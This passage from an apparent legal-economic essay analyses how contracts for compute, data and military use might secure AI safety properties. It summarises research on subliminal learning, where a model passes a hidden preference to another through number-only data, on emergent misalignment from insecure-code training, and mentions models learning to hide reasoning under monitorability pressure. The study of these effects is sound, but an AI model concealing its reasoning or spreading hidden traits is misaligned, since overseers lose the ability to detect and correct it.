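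An independent body would know only what the contract entitled it to see, and would need expert staff to make sense of it. Its main advantage is that the contract could forbid it to accept money from either side, so Orrin could not buy its permission as it could buy Fellgate's. Its members could still misuse the right by taking bribes or favouring a future employer. Hart and colleagues consider both corrupt and lazy officials, and warn that a lazy one may fail to supervise contractors or enforce important terms. Making the body a non-profit would help only somewhat, since Hart notes that a non-profit prison could still cut quality and spend the savings on salaries. Members would lose little money if they failed to act, but the public might blame them for an accident. Fear of blame could also make them too cautious, because nobody outside Orrin would notice the harm from an unnecessary delay.

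A body of this kind can work with a vague mandate. Tirole notes that governments routinely give agencies very loose objectives, such as setting "just and reasonable rates" for electricity. He also describes ownership as a bundle of decision rights, which suggests that the rights could be divided. The body could have the right to pause a training run after a warning, while Orrin kept every other decision, including how to serve its existing customers. Fellgate would only have to switch off the machines when the body told it to. This arrangement seems the most promising, if Orrin gives the body enough information to make good decisions.

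### Hold-up by the party that can stop supply

The main objection to giving Fellgate a broad right to stop supply is that it could use the right for hold-up. Suppose Fellgate announces safety concerns the week before Orrin begins its most important training run, and a six-month halt would cost Orrin $3 billion in addition to its fee. If Orrin has to keep paying during the halt, Fellgate loses nothing by carrying out the threat. If they split the savings from avoiding the halt equally, Fellgate could charge $1.5 billion to drop its concerns. If Orrin foresaw this, it might divide its work among several suppliers, like the power plant between the mines, even if that made training slower and more expensive.

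The contract could suspend the fee during a halt. Fellgate would then lose $1 billion by carrying out its threat, so Orrin might refuse to give in, at least when chips are not scarce. But suspending the fee also punishes Fellgate for stopping a model that really is dangerous.

A notice period gives Orrin time to move its work elsewhere, which reduces what Fellgate can demand. But a dangerous training run would continue during that period. The parties could instead let Fellgate pause work immediately for up to two weeks and require notice or outside approval for a longer pause. Two weeks of Orrin's capacity costs about $77 million. Delays from a badly timed pause could cost more, but Fellgate would have far less bargaining power than if it could stop Orrin for six months.

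They could also require Fellgate to state its grounds. A term that let Fellgate stop Orrin only on "new evidence of serious risk to the public" would cover a property discovered in 2029. It would also prevent Fellgate from openly stopping Orrin over the price or to get the chips, though Fellgate might try to disguise those reasons. Narrower grounds would prevent more abuse, but they would turn the residual right back into a specific one, so Fellgate would again be unable to act on dangers that nobody had foreseen.

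Stated grounds are more useful if somebody reviews them. The reviewers would only have to decide whether Fellgate had evidence that would worry a reasonable expert, which is easier to prove than whether the model was safe. The contract could make Fellgate compensate Orrin if the reviewers rejected its reasons. If a competitor would gain $500 million from a false alarm, compensation of $1 billion would be enough to deter it as long as the reviewers were more than 50% likely to reject the alarm. But an honest owner that saw a 10% chance of a mistaken rejection would face an expected cost of $100 million for raising the alarm and would gain almost nothing by being right, so it would probably stay silent. Raising the alarm would be less expensive for an honest owner if the contract required the reviewers' approval before any long halt and reserved compensation for bad faith.

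## Will a court enforce a promise to meet standards that do not yet exist?

A supplier with no right to stop a developer can still sue it for breaking a promise. Orrin promised to develop its models "responsibly", and in 2029 Fellgate's lawyers would probably argue that no responsible developer would keep training a model without the new property. A court would first have to decide whether "responsibly" is definite enough to enforce.

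American contract law comes mainly from state court decisions. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of those decisions, treats terms as reasonably certain if a court can use them to tell whether a party broke the contract and to choose a remedy. The parties don't have to describe every future duty, but a judge needs something to compare the developer's conduct with. A contract about advanced AI can therefore leave decisions to the future only within limits, as O'Keefe explains in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*.

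### "Professional skill" and "best efforts"

In *Proteus Books v. Cherry Lane Music* (1989), an American distributor had promised a British publisher to use "due professional skill" in selling its books. The distributor argued that the phrase was too vague to enforce. The federal appeals court in New York, applying New York law, disagreed because evidence of industry practice could show what the phrase required.

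In *Pinnacle Books v. Harlequin* (1981), by contrast, the court refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts". Pinnacle published a series of thrillers called *The Executioner*. Its author could take new books elsewhere only if he and Pinnacle failed to agree on a renewal after using their best efforts. When he moved to Harlequin, Pinnacle sued Harlequin for interfering with the contract. The court found the promise unenforceable because the contract gave no objective standard for measuring how hard the author and Pinnacle had tried to agree.

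A court can enforce a promise of "best efforts" when it has something to compare the performance with. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), also decided under New York law, the brewer Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised to use its best efforts to keep sales high. It then cut back its promotion and let sales collapse. The court compared this with what a prudent brewer would have done and held that Falstaff had broken its promise. Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but it could not consider only its own profits. Many firms sell beer or distribute books, so witnesses can describe how to do those jobs well, but there is no trade practice for how low a royalty an author should accept.

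English courts make a similar distinction. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the Court of Appeal enforced an airport's promise to use its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost services, even though this meant opening outside its normal hours at a loss.

### What "best available AI safety practice" would need

If Orrin had promised to follow "best available AI safety practice", a court would have more evidence to judge by than the judge had in *Pinnacle*, since developers publish safety policies and test results, and experts could testify about them. But Orrin and Fellgate could still disagree about most of the words. "Best" might mean the practice of the most careful developer or the best method in any research paper. "Available" might exclude a method that doubles the cost of training. "Practice" suggests something that people already do.

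That last word would hurt Fellgate in the spring of 2029. If researchers have only just described the new property, perhaps no developer tests for it yet, and Orrin's witnesses could truthfully say that Orrin was doing what everyone else did. Industry practice makes a vague promise enforceable, but it also lets the industry set its own standard. A court deciding an accident case can sometimes require more than industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court in New York held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tug owners did not provide them. It reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The court was not interpreting a promise to follow industry practice, so Fellgate would be unwise to rely on the case.

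These cases suggest that a better clause would name the developers whose practice counts and say whether Orrin must match the best of them or the typical one. It would treat published methods as available after a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, even if nobody had adopted them. It would also cap what Orrin must spend and reapply the standard before each training run. Fellgate would still have to prove a breach, but the court would have a clearer standard to apply.

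Musk's phrase "actions that harm humanity", if it is in SpaceX's contract, would be harder for a court to apply because no industry has a practice for measuring such harm. New York courts are reluctant to throw out a term that businesspeople have relied on, so a judge applying New York law would probably look for a core meaning, such as severe physical harm to many people. The political bias that Musk complained about would be unlikely to qualify. New York law also implies a duty of good faith in every contract, so SpaceX could not use the phrase as a pretext for getting its chips back, although Anthropic might find the pretext hard to prove.

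### Agreeing to agree later

Fellgate and Orrin could instead have promised to agree on new safety requirements when researchers discovered new risks. A New York court would probably not enforce that promise. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a tenant had the right to renew a shop's lease at a rent "to be agreed upon". New York's highest court refused to enforce this clause, calling it a mere agreement to agree. The court added that the clause could have been enforceable if the lease had included a method for calculating the rent or pointed to some outside standard.

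A promise to negotiate requires less. In *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987), a federal judge in New York explained that parties can bind themselves to a framework and to negotiate the open terms in good faith. Neither may then walk away without trying or insist on terms that contradict the framework, but they may honestly fail to agree. Suppose Orrin offers to retrain its model if Fellgate waives the $1 billion fee for the idle months. Fellgate offers to waive a quarter of it, and they give up after several weeks of bargaining in good faith. Both have kept their promise, and Orrin can go on training.

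Even the duty to negotiate may not be enforceable under New York law. *Pinnacle* suggests that the duty needs measurable standards, but in *Thompson v. Liquichimica* (1979) another judge of the same court had treated a promise to use best efforts to reach an agreement as enforceable. A drafter can reduce the risk by specifying what the parties must do, such as meet within ten days and exchange test results.

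In English law, by contrast, a bare agreement to negotiate in good faith is unenforceable. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held this in *Walford v Miles* (1992), reasoning that each side is entitled to pursue its own interests and may withdraw at any time. French law requires good faith in negotiations whether or not the parties promised it, but someone who negotiates in bad faith does not have to compensate the other side for the profits the contract would have brought. In all these systems, the contract needs a rule for what happens if the talks fail. Orrin has little reason to concede anything if it may keep training in the meantime, but if it must stop, Fellgate can demand a lot in return for its consent.

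### When training stops

Orrin might stop because the government has ordered developers to stop training models that lack the property, or it might stop by choice. Either way, Orrin would want a court to excuse it from paying Fellgate.

Under the doctrine of impracticability, American courts can excuse a party when an event makes performance impracticable, both sides had assumed the event would not happen, and the party seeking the excuse did not cause it. The Restatement treats a government order as such an event. But Orrin's main duty under the take-or-pay contract is to pay, which an order to stop training does not prevent.

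Frustration of purpose fits the problem better, because it can excuse a party that is still able to perform but would get almost nothing in return. O'Keefe cites a wartime Californian case in which the court released a business from its rental of neon signs after lighting restrictions made them useless at night. But in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), decided the same year, California's highest court ruled against a car dealer who had leased premises before the government restricted sales of new cars. The dealer still had to pay the rent, because the government had not banned all sales and the premises had other uses. A halt to training looks more like the second case if Orrin can use the chips to serve customers or rent them to someone else. An order to switch off the whole data centre would be more like the neon sign case, though six months without power might only suspend a five-year contract.

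Foreseeability is another obstacle, because New York courts excuse nonperformance for impossibility only when the parties could not have foreseen the event or guarded against it. Fellgate could point out that governments were already debating limits on AI in 2027, and that Orrin could have asked for a term covering them.

A developer will also have trouble claiming frustration if the government's order left it a choice. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a fishing company operated five trawlers that needed licences, one of them chartered from another company. The government granted three licences. The company used them for other boats, then claimed that the lack of a licence had frustrated the charter. The Privy Council, hearing the case from Canada, rejected the claim because the company had chosen which boats to leave out. English courts follow the same rule. Orrin would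 face this argument if the government capped its total training and Orrin chose to idle Fellgate's data centre instead of another supplier's.

Orrin has almost no defence if it stops by choice. In *407 East 61st Garage v. Savoy Fifth Avenue* (1968), a hotel had given a garage operator the right to serve its guests for five years, but closed early because it was losing money. New York's highest court held that financial difficulty did not make the hotel's performance impossible. A developer that stopped for safety would have a more admirable reason, but it would still have chosen to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic presented their 2026 pauses as their own decisions, so these doctrines would probably not have excused them from paying for compute.

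A better route is a force majeure clause, which lists events that suspend or end the parties' duties. New York courts read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance its lease required, and the court refused to excuse the rink because the clause did not mention losing insurance. Many force majeure clauses also exclude duties to pay money, which would make them useless to Orrin. But a take-or-pay buyer can get relief if the contract provides for it. In *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985), a potash company had to pay for a minimum amount of gas unless it was unable to take the gas for reasons beyond its control. After New Mexico tightened its air-pollution rules, the company adopted a process that used much less gas. A federal appeals court applying New Mexico law excused it from the minimum payment.

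A clause that covers only government orders gives the developer a reason to wait for one. If officials privately ask Orrin to stop, agreeing might cost it $1 billion that it would not owe after a formal order. But if the clause covered any pause for safety, Orrin could use it to stop paying whenever it had bought too much capacity. The parties could instead agree to halve the fee for up to six months if a named scientific panel confirmed the danger. That would cost Fellgate at most $500 million, and its lenders would presumably want a higher price in exchange.

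Courts outside the United States may give Orrin more or less relief than American courts would. English law has no separate doctrine of impracticability, and frustration ends a contract, so a judge cannot use it to reduce the fee. Under article 1195 of the French Civil Code, a party can ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes its performance excessively expensive. It must keep performing in the meantime, and if the talks fail, a judge can revise the contract or end it. Section 313 of the German Civil Code allows a court to adapt a contract when its basis has changed seriously. Neither provision would be likely to help a developer that had expressly accepted the risk in a take-or-pay term or had simply changed its mind.

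### Law at signing or law at performance

A government order can change what the parties may do, but many contracts also refer to the law through words such as "lawful" and "applicable law". If the law changes after signing, those words may mean something different. Lawyers can settle which version applies by referring to a law "as amended from time to time" or "as in force on the date of signing". OpenAI had a dispute over wording that didn't clearly do either.

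On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its models on classified networks. Anthropic had refused such a deal without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). On 28 February OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said the contract referred to surveillance and weapons rules as they then existed, so the Pentagon would have to follow those rules even if it later changed them.

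| Published wording | Likely effect if the Pentagon relaxes its rules |
|---|---|
| use "for all lawful purposes" | the Pentagon may do more |
| no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | the ban covers fewer cases |
| testing under "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" | disputed, because the reference is dated |
| added in March: no intentional domestic surveillance | the ban probably remains, but its scope is disputed |

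Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an article for the research company Answer.AI, that the published wording does not do what OpenAI claimed. They read "lawful" as referring to the law at the time of use. The limit on weapons adds little, in their view, because it applies only where some other rule requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. They read the sentence about the directive as a statement of fact that does not make any of the directive part of the contract. They add that even the 2023 version allows autonomous weapons that pass its tests.

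OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, replied on X that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. OpenAI's intention alone would not be enough, because American courts would look first at the words and at what both parties understood by them. Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reported that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim. He thought it arguable that the dated reference locked in the 2023 version of the directive, but he considered the directive little practical barrier anyway.

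The argument from the wording is stronger than some of the case law Howard and Versweyveld cite for it. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), for example, a railway had promised a couple free passes for life, and Congress later banned free passes. The Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. The new law in that case prohibited what the contract required, whereas OpenAI's critics worry about new rules that permit something the contract was supposed to prevent. The Pentagon can legally hold itself to a stricter standard than the law requires, so a contract could impose one. According to Zvi, Anthropic's original contract had done so, with explicit prohibitions that did not depend on what was lawful.

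Howard and Versweyveld also rely on *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished it. The contracts did not stop Congress from changing the law, they explain, but the Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed the banks damages. A contract can therefore sometimes make the government pay for a change in the law. However, Howard and Versweyveld note that under American federal law the government is not liable for the effect of its "public and general" acts on its own contracts. Lawyers could dispute whether a new Pentagon weapons policy is such an act.

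### Amendments, redactions and new rules

OpenAI and the Pentagon soon agreed on additional language, published on 2 March, that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two had not yet formally signed it. The addition did not change the published wording on weapons or add a date to "applicable law".

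Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new terms were an improvement if the Pentagon carried them out in good faith. But in a reply that Zvi quotes, he showed how a hostile government lawyer could evade them. He noted that surveillance has a technical meaning in intelligence law, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased data is not surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that a single search isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because both words imply persistence. A promise that names a banned activity is therefore still uncertain if one side can substitute a narrower technical definition.

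The full contract might answer some of these objections. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Mulligan first promised a more comprehensive explanation of the terms and then denied that she was obliged to share them. The Pentagon later released a copy of the February amendment under freedom-of-information law, but the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which is a broader ban than the one in the published passage. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar claim in principles that OpenAI issued in July. Answer.AI's criticism of the wording OpenAI chose to publish is persuasive, but outsiders cannot tell whether it holds for the whole agreement.

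Meanwhile, the Pentagon's rules were changing. In April it revised its guidance on choosing targets, which now envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. If a new version requires less human control, the published ban on autonomous weapons will cover less, without OpenAI having agreed to amend its contract.

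Tying the contract to later law can also help OpenAI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into statute and require human judgment in planning attacks. If Congress passed the bill, "lawful purposes" would cover fewer uses, and the Pentagon could not reverse that on its own.

OpenAI relies on control as well as promises. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps full discretion over their safeguards and can update the programs that detect forbidden uses. This resembles a residual control right, because OpenAI could respond to a new danger without proving that the contract mentioned it. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published Pentagon contract papers that called for models with "minimal refusal rates".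 A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it.

OpenAI may lose the contract if it uses this control. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. OpenAI can also end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it, but it would lose the customer.

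### Freezing the rules

A stabilisation clause would expressly provide the protection against later changes in law that OpenAI said its contract provided. Such clauses are common in agreements between foreign investors and the governments of countries where they build mines or pipelines. Under a freezing clause, the project stays subject to the law in force at signing. An economic-equilibrium clause lets new laws apply but requires the government to compensate the investor for the costs those laws impose. Arbitrators usually enforce these terms under the contract's chosen law or international law, often by awarding money.

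National courts may be less willing to enforce freezing clauses. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that an American court would enforce one against the federal government. English courts have long held that the government cannot contract away its freedom to act in matters of state. French administrative law lets public authorities change their contracts in the public interest but generally makes them compensate the other side, so its effect is closer to that of an economic-equilibrium clause.

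Investors want stabilisation because a government could otherwise wait until they have built a pipeline and then raise taxes on it, which is another form of hold-up. But a stabilisation clause can also protect a weak safety rule. In 2003 Amnesty International criticised the agreements for an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey, arguing that the duty to compensate the companies would discourage Turkey from strengthening human-rights and environmental protections. The BP-led consortium then promised not to use the terms against certain laws of this kind. If a country had promised to hold Orrin only to the safety rules of 2027 and wanted to require the new property in 2029, it might have to pay the $1.5 billion cost of retraining or exempt Orrin's models.

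A freeze between private companies is less powerful because they cannot exempt themselves from a new statute. But if Fellgate and Orrin's contract defined "safety law" as the law of January 2027, Orrin could break the 2029 statute without breaking its promise to Fellgate. The regulator could still act, but Fellgate might have no contractual ground to object. Freezing a standard can also preserve its gaps. According to NOTUS, Directive 3000.09 does not set specific testing protocols for AI, so holding the Pentagon to the 2023 text would preserve that omission along with the directive's protections.

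The parties could avoid much of this by requiring whichever is stricter, the rule at signing or the rule at performance. OpenAI would then keep the 2023 directive as a minimum and benefit from any tighter law. This works well for a numerical limit, such as a maximum failure rate, but less well when a new rule drops one test and adds another, because someone has to decide which version is stricter overall. The old rule could also become harmful. If researchers found that optimising for Orrin's promised monitorability score made its models hide their reasoning, Orrin would still have to meet the score. And if no government had acted on the new property by 2029, neither version of the law would require it.

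## Can a training-data licence fix properties of models trained later?

Orrin's contract with Fellgate covers the machines Orrin uses to train its models. A data licence covers what the models learn from, so it might seem a better way to secure a property of the finished model. If a supplier could promise safe data, perhaps Orrin would get a safe model without anyone having to describe what makes it safe.

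Data licences involve much less money than compute contracts. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years (404 Media, *Reddit*). One of them, with Google, was reportedly worth $60 million a year, enough for about a day and a half of computing at the price SpaceX charged Anthropic in June 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that a technology company had offered $2,500 per book to train on some HarperCollins nonfiction for up to three years.

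### What data licences regulate

Most large licences are private, but some companies publish standard ones. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development* is a template for sharing data to train open models (the title doesn't refer to the company OpenAI). Nvidia's *Data Agreement for Model Training* (2025) covers datasets that Nvidia gives to other developers. Defined.ai sells speech, text and image data under its *Data License Agreement*, which took effect in 2022 on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

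| | Microsoft | Nvidia | Defined.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | training one named model | training the customer's own models | internal business, including selling models trained on the data |
| Quality of the data | "as is", unless the parties add a certification | "as is" | "as is" |
| Exit without a breach | 90 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice |
| Data after the end | customer deletes it | customer deletes it within 14 days | customer deletes or returns it and certifies this |
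| Checks | none | written confirmation of deletion on request | supplier may inspect the customer's records |

None of the three suppliers promises that its data is safe to train on. Their promises about where the data came from mostly concern legal rights. Defined.ai will defend its customers against claims that their permitted use infringes American intellectual property or data-protection rights, whereas Nvidia leaves copyright problems to the customer. Defined.ai's audit clause is mainly for calculating what the customer owes.

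Nvidia's licence comes closest to including a safety term, because it requires customers to use the datasets consistently with separate "Trustworthy AI" terms published online. That duty continues after the agreement ends, but by then the customer has deleted the datasets, and it is unclear whether running a model trained on them still counts as "using" them. The licence also forbids customers to publish test results about the datasets without Nvidia's permission, although they may publish results about their own models. A researcher who found that a dataset had a strange effect on models might need Nvidia's consent to publish the evidence.

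Licensors sometimes control how a future model behaves, when they know what they want to prevent. Defined.ai lets customers sell models trained on its recordings only if the models do not reproduce a contributor's recognisable voice. HarperCollins said its deal had clear guardrails on model output to protect authors' rights. Microsoft's template requires the developer to publish the trained model under an open-source licence, and this duty lasts as long as the developer uses the model, even after the agreement ends. So a data licence can impose a lasting duty about a model that did not exist at signing, if the drafter can describe the duty.

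Even when a licence describes a permitted use, its scope can become unclear as products change. In December 2021 the legal publisher Fastcase licensed American court decisions to Alexi, which sold legal research memos. LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) explains that the licence allowed "internal research purposes" and banned commercial or competing uses. Alexi later launched a chat product that lets customers ask questions directly and open the full text of cases. In its complaint, Fastcase (2025) interprets "internal research" as work by Alexi's own staff lawyers. Alexi answers that only its software searches the data, that the agreement never uses the word "human", and that Fastcase always knew Alexi was selling AI-generated research.

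Alexi also claims that the dispute is a pretext. It alleges that Clio, which bought Fastcase's parent company in 2025, wanted to escape a term that would let any buyer of Alexi purchase Fastcase's whole archive. Fastcase replies that its motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract. Although this dispute is commercial, a data licensor could also use a vague safety clause as a pretext for escaping terms it no longer wants.

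### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of them without mentioning the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. The student often named the teacher's animal.

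How often it did so depended on the training method. The usual method in these experiments is LoRA, which leaves the model's existing weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a table of the model's weights, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A,

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training would adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 would adjust 64,000. With a teacher that loved wolves, the results for Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, were as follows.

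| Rank | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| before training | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 256 | 22.0% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They generated the numbers the same way throughout, so the differences came from how they trained the student. A data supplier can promise what is in a file, but the buyer decides how to train on it and what else to mix with it. The same file can leave a model liking wolves more, less or about as much as before.

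The buyer could easily miss the effect too. Nief and colleagues trained some student models with an opening instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when the test used the same introduction, but in only 0.9% when it introduced them as Qwen. A contract that let the buyer reject bad data after testing a model would have to specify details like the test's opening instruction, which nobody would have thought relevant before 2025.

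Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour, so it may matter little to a developer that trains all of a model's weights. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. Someone drafting a data licence today could name the effect but would struggle to judge how much to pay for protection against it.

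### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues also reported in 2025, begins with data that has a visible defect. Researchers train a model on a narrow set of examples in which it writes code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model can then give misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or social views, which are unrelated to code. It may still refuse a direct request for harmful help, so it could pass a test that measured only refusals.

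Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three model families, with both full fine-tuning and the smallest possible LoRA adapter, so it seems more robust than subliminal learning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven: some questions drew much worse answers than others. Among the learning schedules tested, no strong one learned the narrow task equally well and left the model better aligned. But the model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer could use that information to decide whether to train on a dataset, but the dataset's supplier normally lacks the access to the model needed to obtain it.

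### Would a warranty of "no harmful content" have helped?

Suppose the supplier of each of these datasets had warranted that it contained "no harmful content", and that a court would find those words definite enough to enforce. The supplier of the numbers would have kept its promise even if the teacher had a preference much worse than one for wolves, because the file would still have contained only numbers.

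Whether the insecure code would breach the warranty is debatable. The buyer could argue that the flaws would harm anyone who ran the code. The supplier could answer that ordinary code is full of flaws, and that a company building a tool to find them would need such examples. The buyer would probably win over the medical advice, at least if following it could injure a patient. The warranty would therefore have worked best for the medical dataset, whose defect a careful buyer was most likely to notice anyway.

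Winning a claim would not repair the model, and it might not bring the buyer much money. Defined.ai caps its liability at what the customer has paid. If Orrin had bought data for $60 million under a similar cap, it could recover at most 4% of the $1.5 billion that retraining would cost. A supplier has so little control over the training that it would be reckless to accept much more liability.

A warranty about where the data came from might have worked better. A promise that no AI model had generated any of the data would have excluded the numbers, even if neither party had heard of subliminal learning. This approach is useful for unknown risks because the parties can exclude a whole source without knowing what is wrong with it. But it would also exclude a great deal of useful data, and it would still allow insecure code written by people. Some suppliers could not honestly make the promise,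 such as the owner of an online forum whose users may have pasted in text from a chatbot.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Data terms are more likely to work when the danger lies in what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing certain biology texts before training would keep a model from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

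O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. A program first checked each document for terms from a list, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a small trained classifier determined whether to keep it. More than 90% of documents were kept without needing the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing every document with two or more of the terms. In the last phase of training, this removed 9.36% of the documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier was also used. A supplier paid by volume would presumably prefer the classifier.

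The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the hazardous knowledge. Filtering also made it harder to train that knowledge into the models later. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and the protection from filtering lasted more than ten times longer than the protection from methods applied after training.

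Filtering did not help when someone gave the model the missing information. Filtered models performed well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine can find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how the model processes harmful text, reduced this problem. But nothing O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with an open-book test.

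The tests also measure factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one, and multiple-choice tests can mislead. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original version of one test. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone, but a contract that named the original test would have kept this flaw. The models were also small by current standards, so the results do not establish that filtering works as well on frontier models.

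In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, expecting this to strengthen the protection. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. So even people who write a dataset to improve safety can be wrong about its effects.

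A named filter would still be a much better contract term than "no harmful content". Most of the texts it removes are not harmful in the ordinary sense, and many are legitimate science, so the vague warranty would probably not have required their removal. A buyer can also check the promise by running the same filter on the delivered files. But the developer has to make the promise, because a publisher that filters its own archive achieves little if the developer gets the same facts from another supplier or the open web. In a cloud contract, Orrin could promise Fellgate to filter everything it trains on.

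Such a term would have given Orrin's model the property that researchers describe in 2029 only if that property happened to be ignorance of something already on the list. A developer can filter out only material it has already identified as dangerous, so if researchers discover a new kind of dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, the developer can remove the relevant texts only from the next model's training data.

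### Restricting what people do with the model

A licence can also restrict how people use the resulting model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed this as a legally enforceable tool for AI developers and others, including people who create data. These licences are often called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). They typically allow people to use and share a model but forbid uses such as harassment or spreading disinformation.

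*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and others, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had restrictions on behaviour and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

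These licences usually require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to attach the same restrictions. If someone leaves them out, the original licensor may have no contract with the people who receive the model next. To enforce the restrictions against them, it would need some other right, such as copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

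Normally only the licensor can enforce the restrictions, so a person harmed by a prohibited use depends on the licensor to act. The data agreements are similar. Microsoft's template bars outsiders from enforcing it, with an optional exception for people who use the trained model. The exception lets these users enforce a term that gives the data provider no rights over what they build, which protects them from the provider but doesn't help anyone they harm.

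Little is known about whether users comply. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking this as "severely lacking". Software can often detect that a program contains licensed code, but it is much worse at detecting what someone uses it for. A large company might be able to monitor how people use its models, but a university laboratory that has published a model usually can't.

People can also forbid only the misuse they can imagine. McDuff and colleagues analysed 308 licences made with an online tool that required some restrictions and let people add others. Clauses about deception were among the most popular, while those about death or bodily injury were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to imagine how a model that generates text could injure anyone. A restriction on use also does not change the model, so Orrin's customers could follow every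 clause while using a model that lacked the new property.

### Taking data back and taking chips back

Most data licences require the customer to delete the data when the licence ends, but this has little effect on a finished model. The law firm Sidley (2026) points out that a trained model generally keeps working after a licence for its training data expires. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that when HarperCollins offered its authors the three-year deal, a literary agent named Gottlieb asked what would happen afterwards, since AI cannot be untrained. The developer still needs compute every time the model answers a question, and continuing access to any outside documents the model looks up before answering.

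| What the supplier withdraws | Model already in use | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | usually keeps working | developer has to train without it |
| Documents the model looks up | loses them at once | loses them too |
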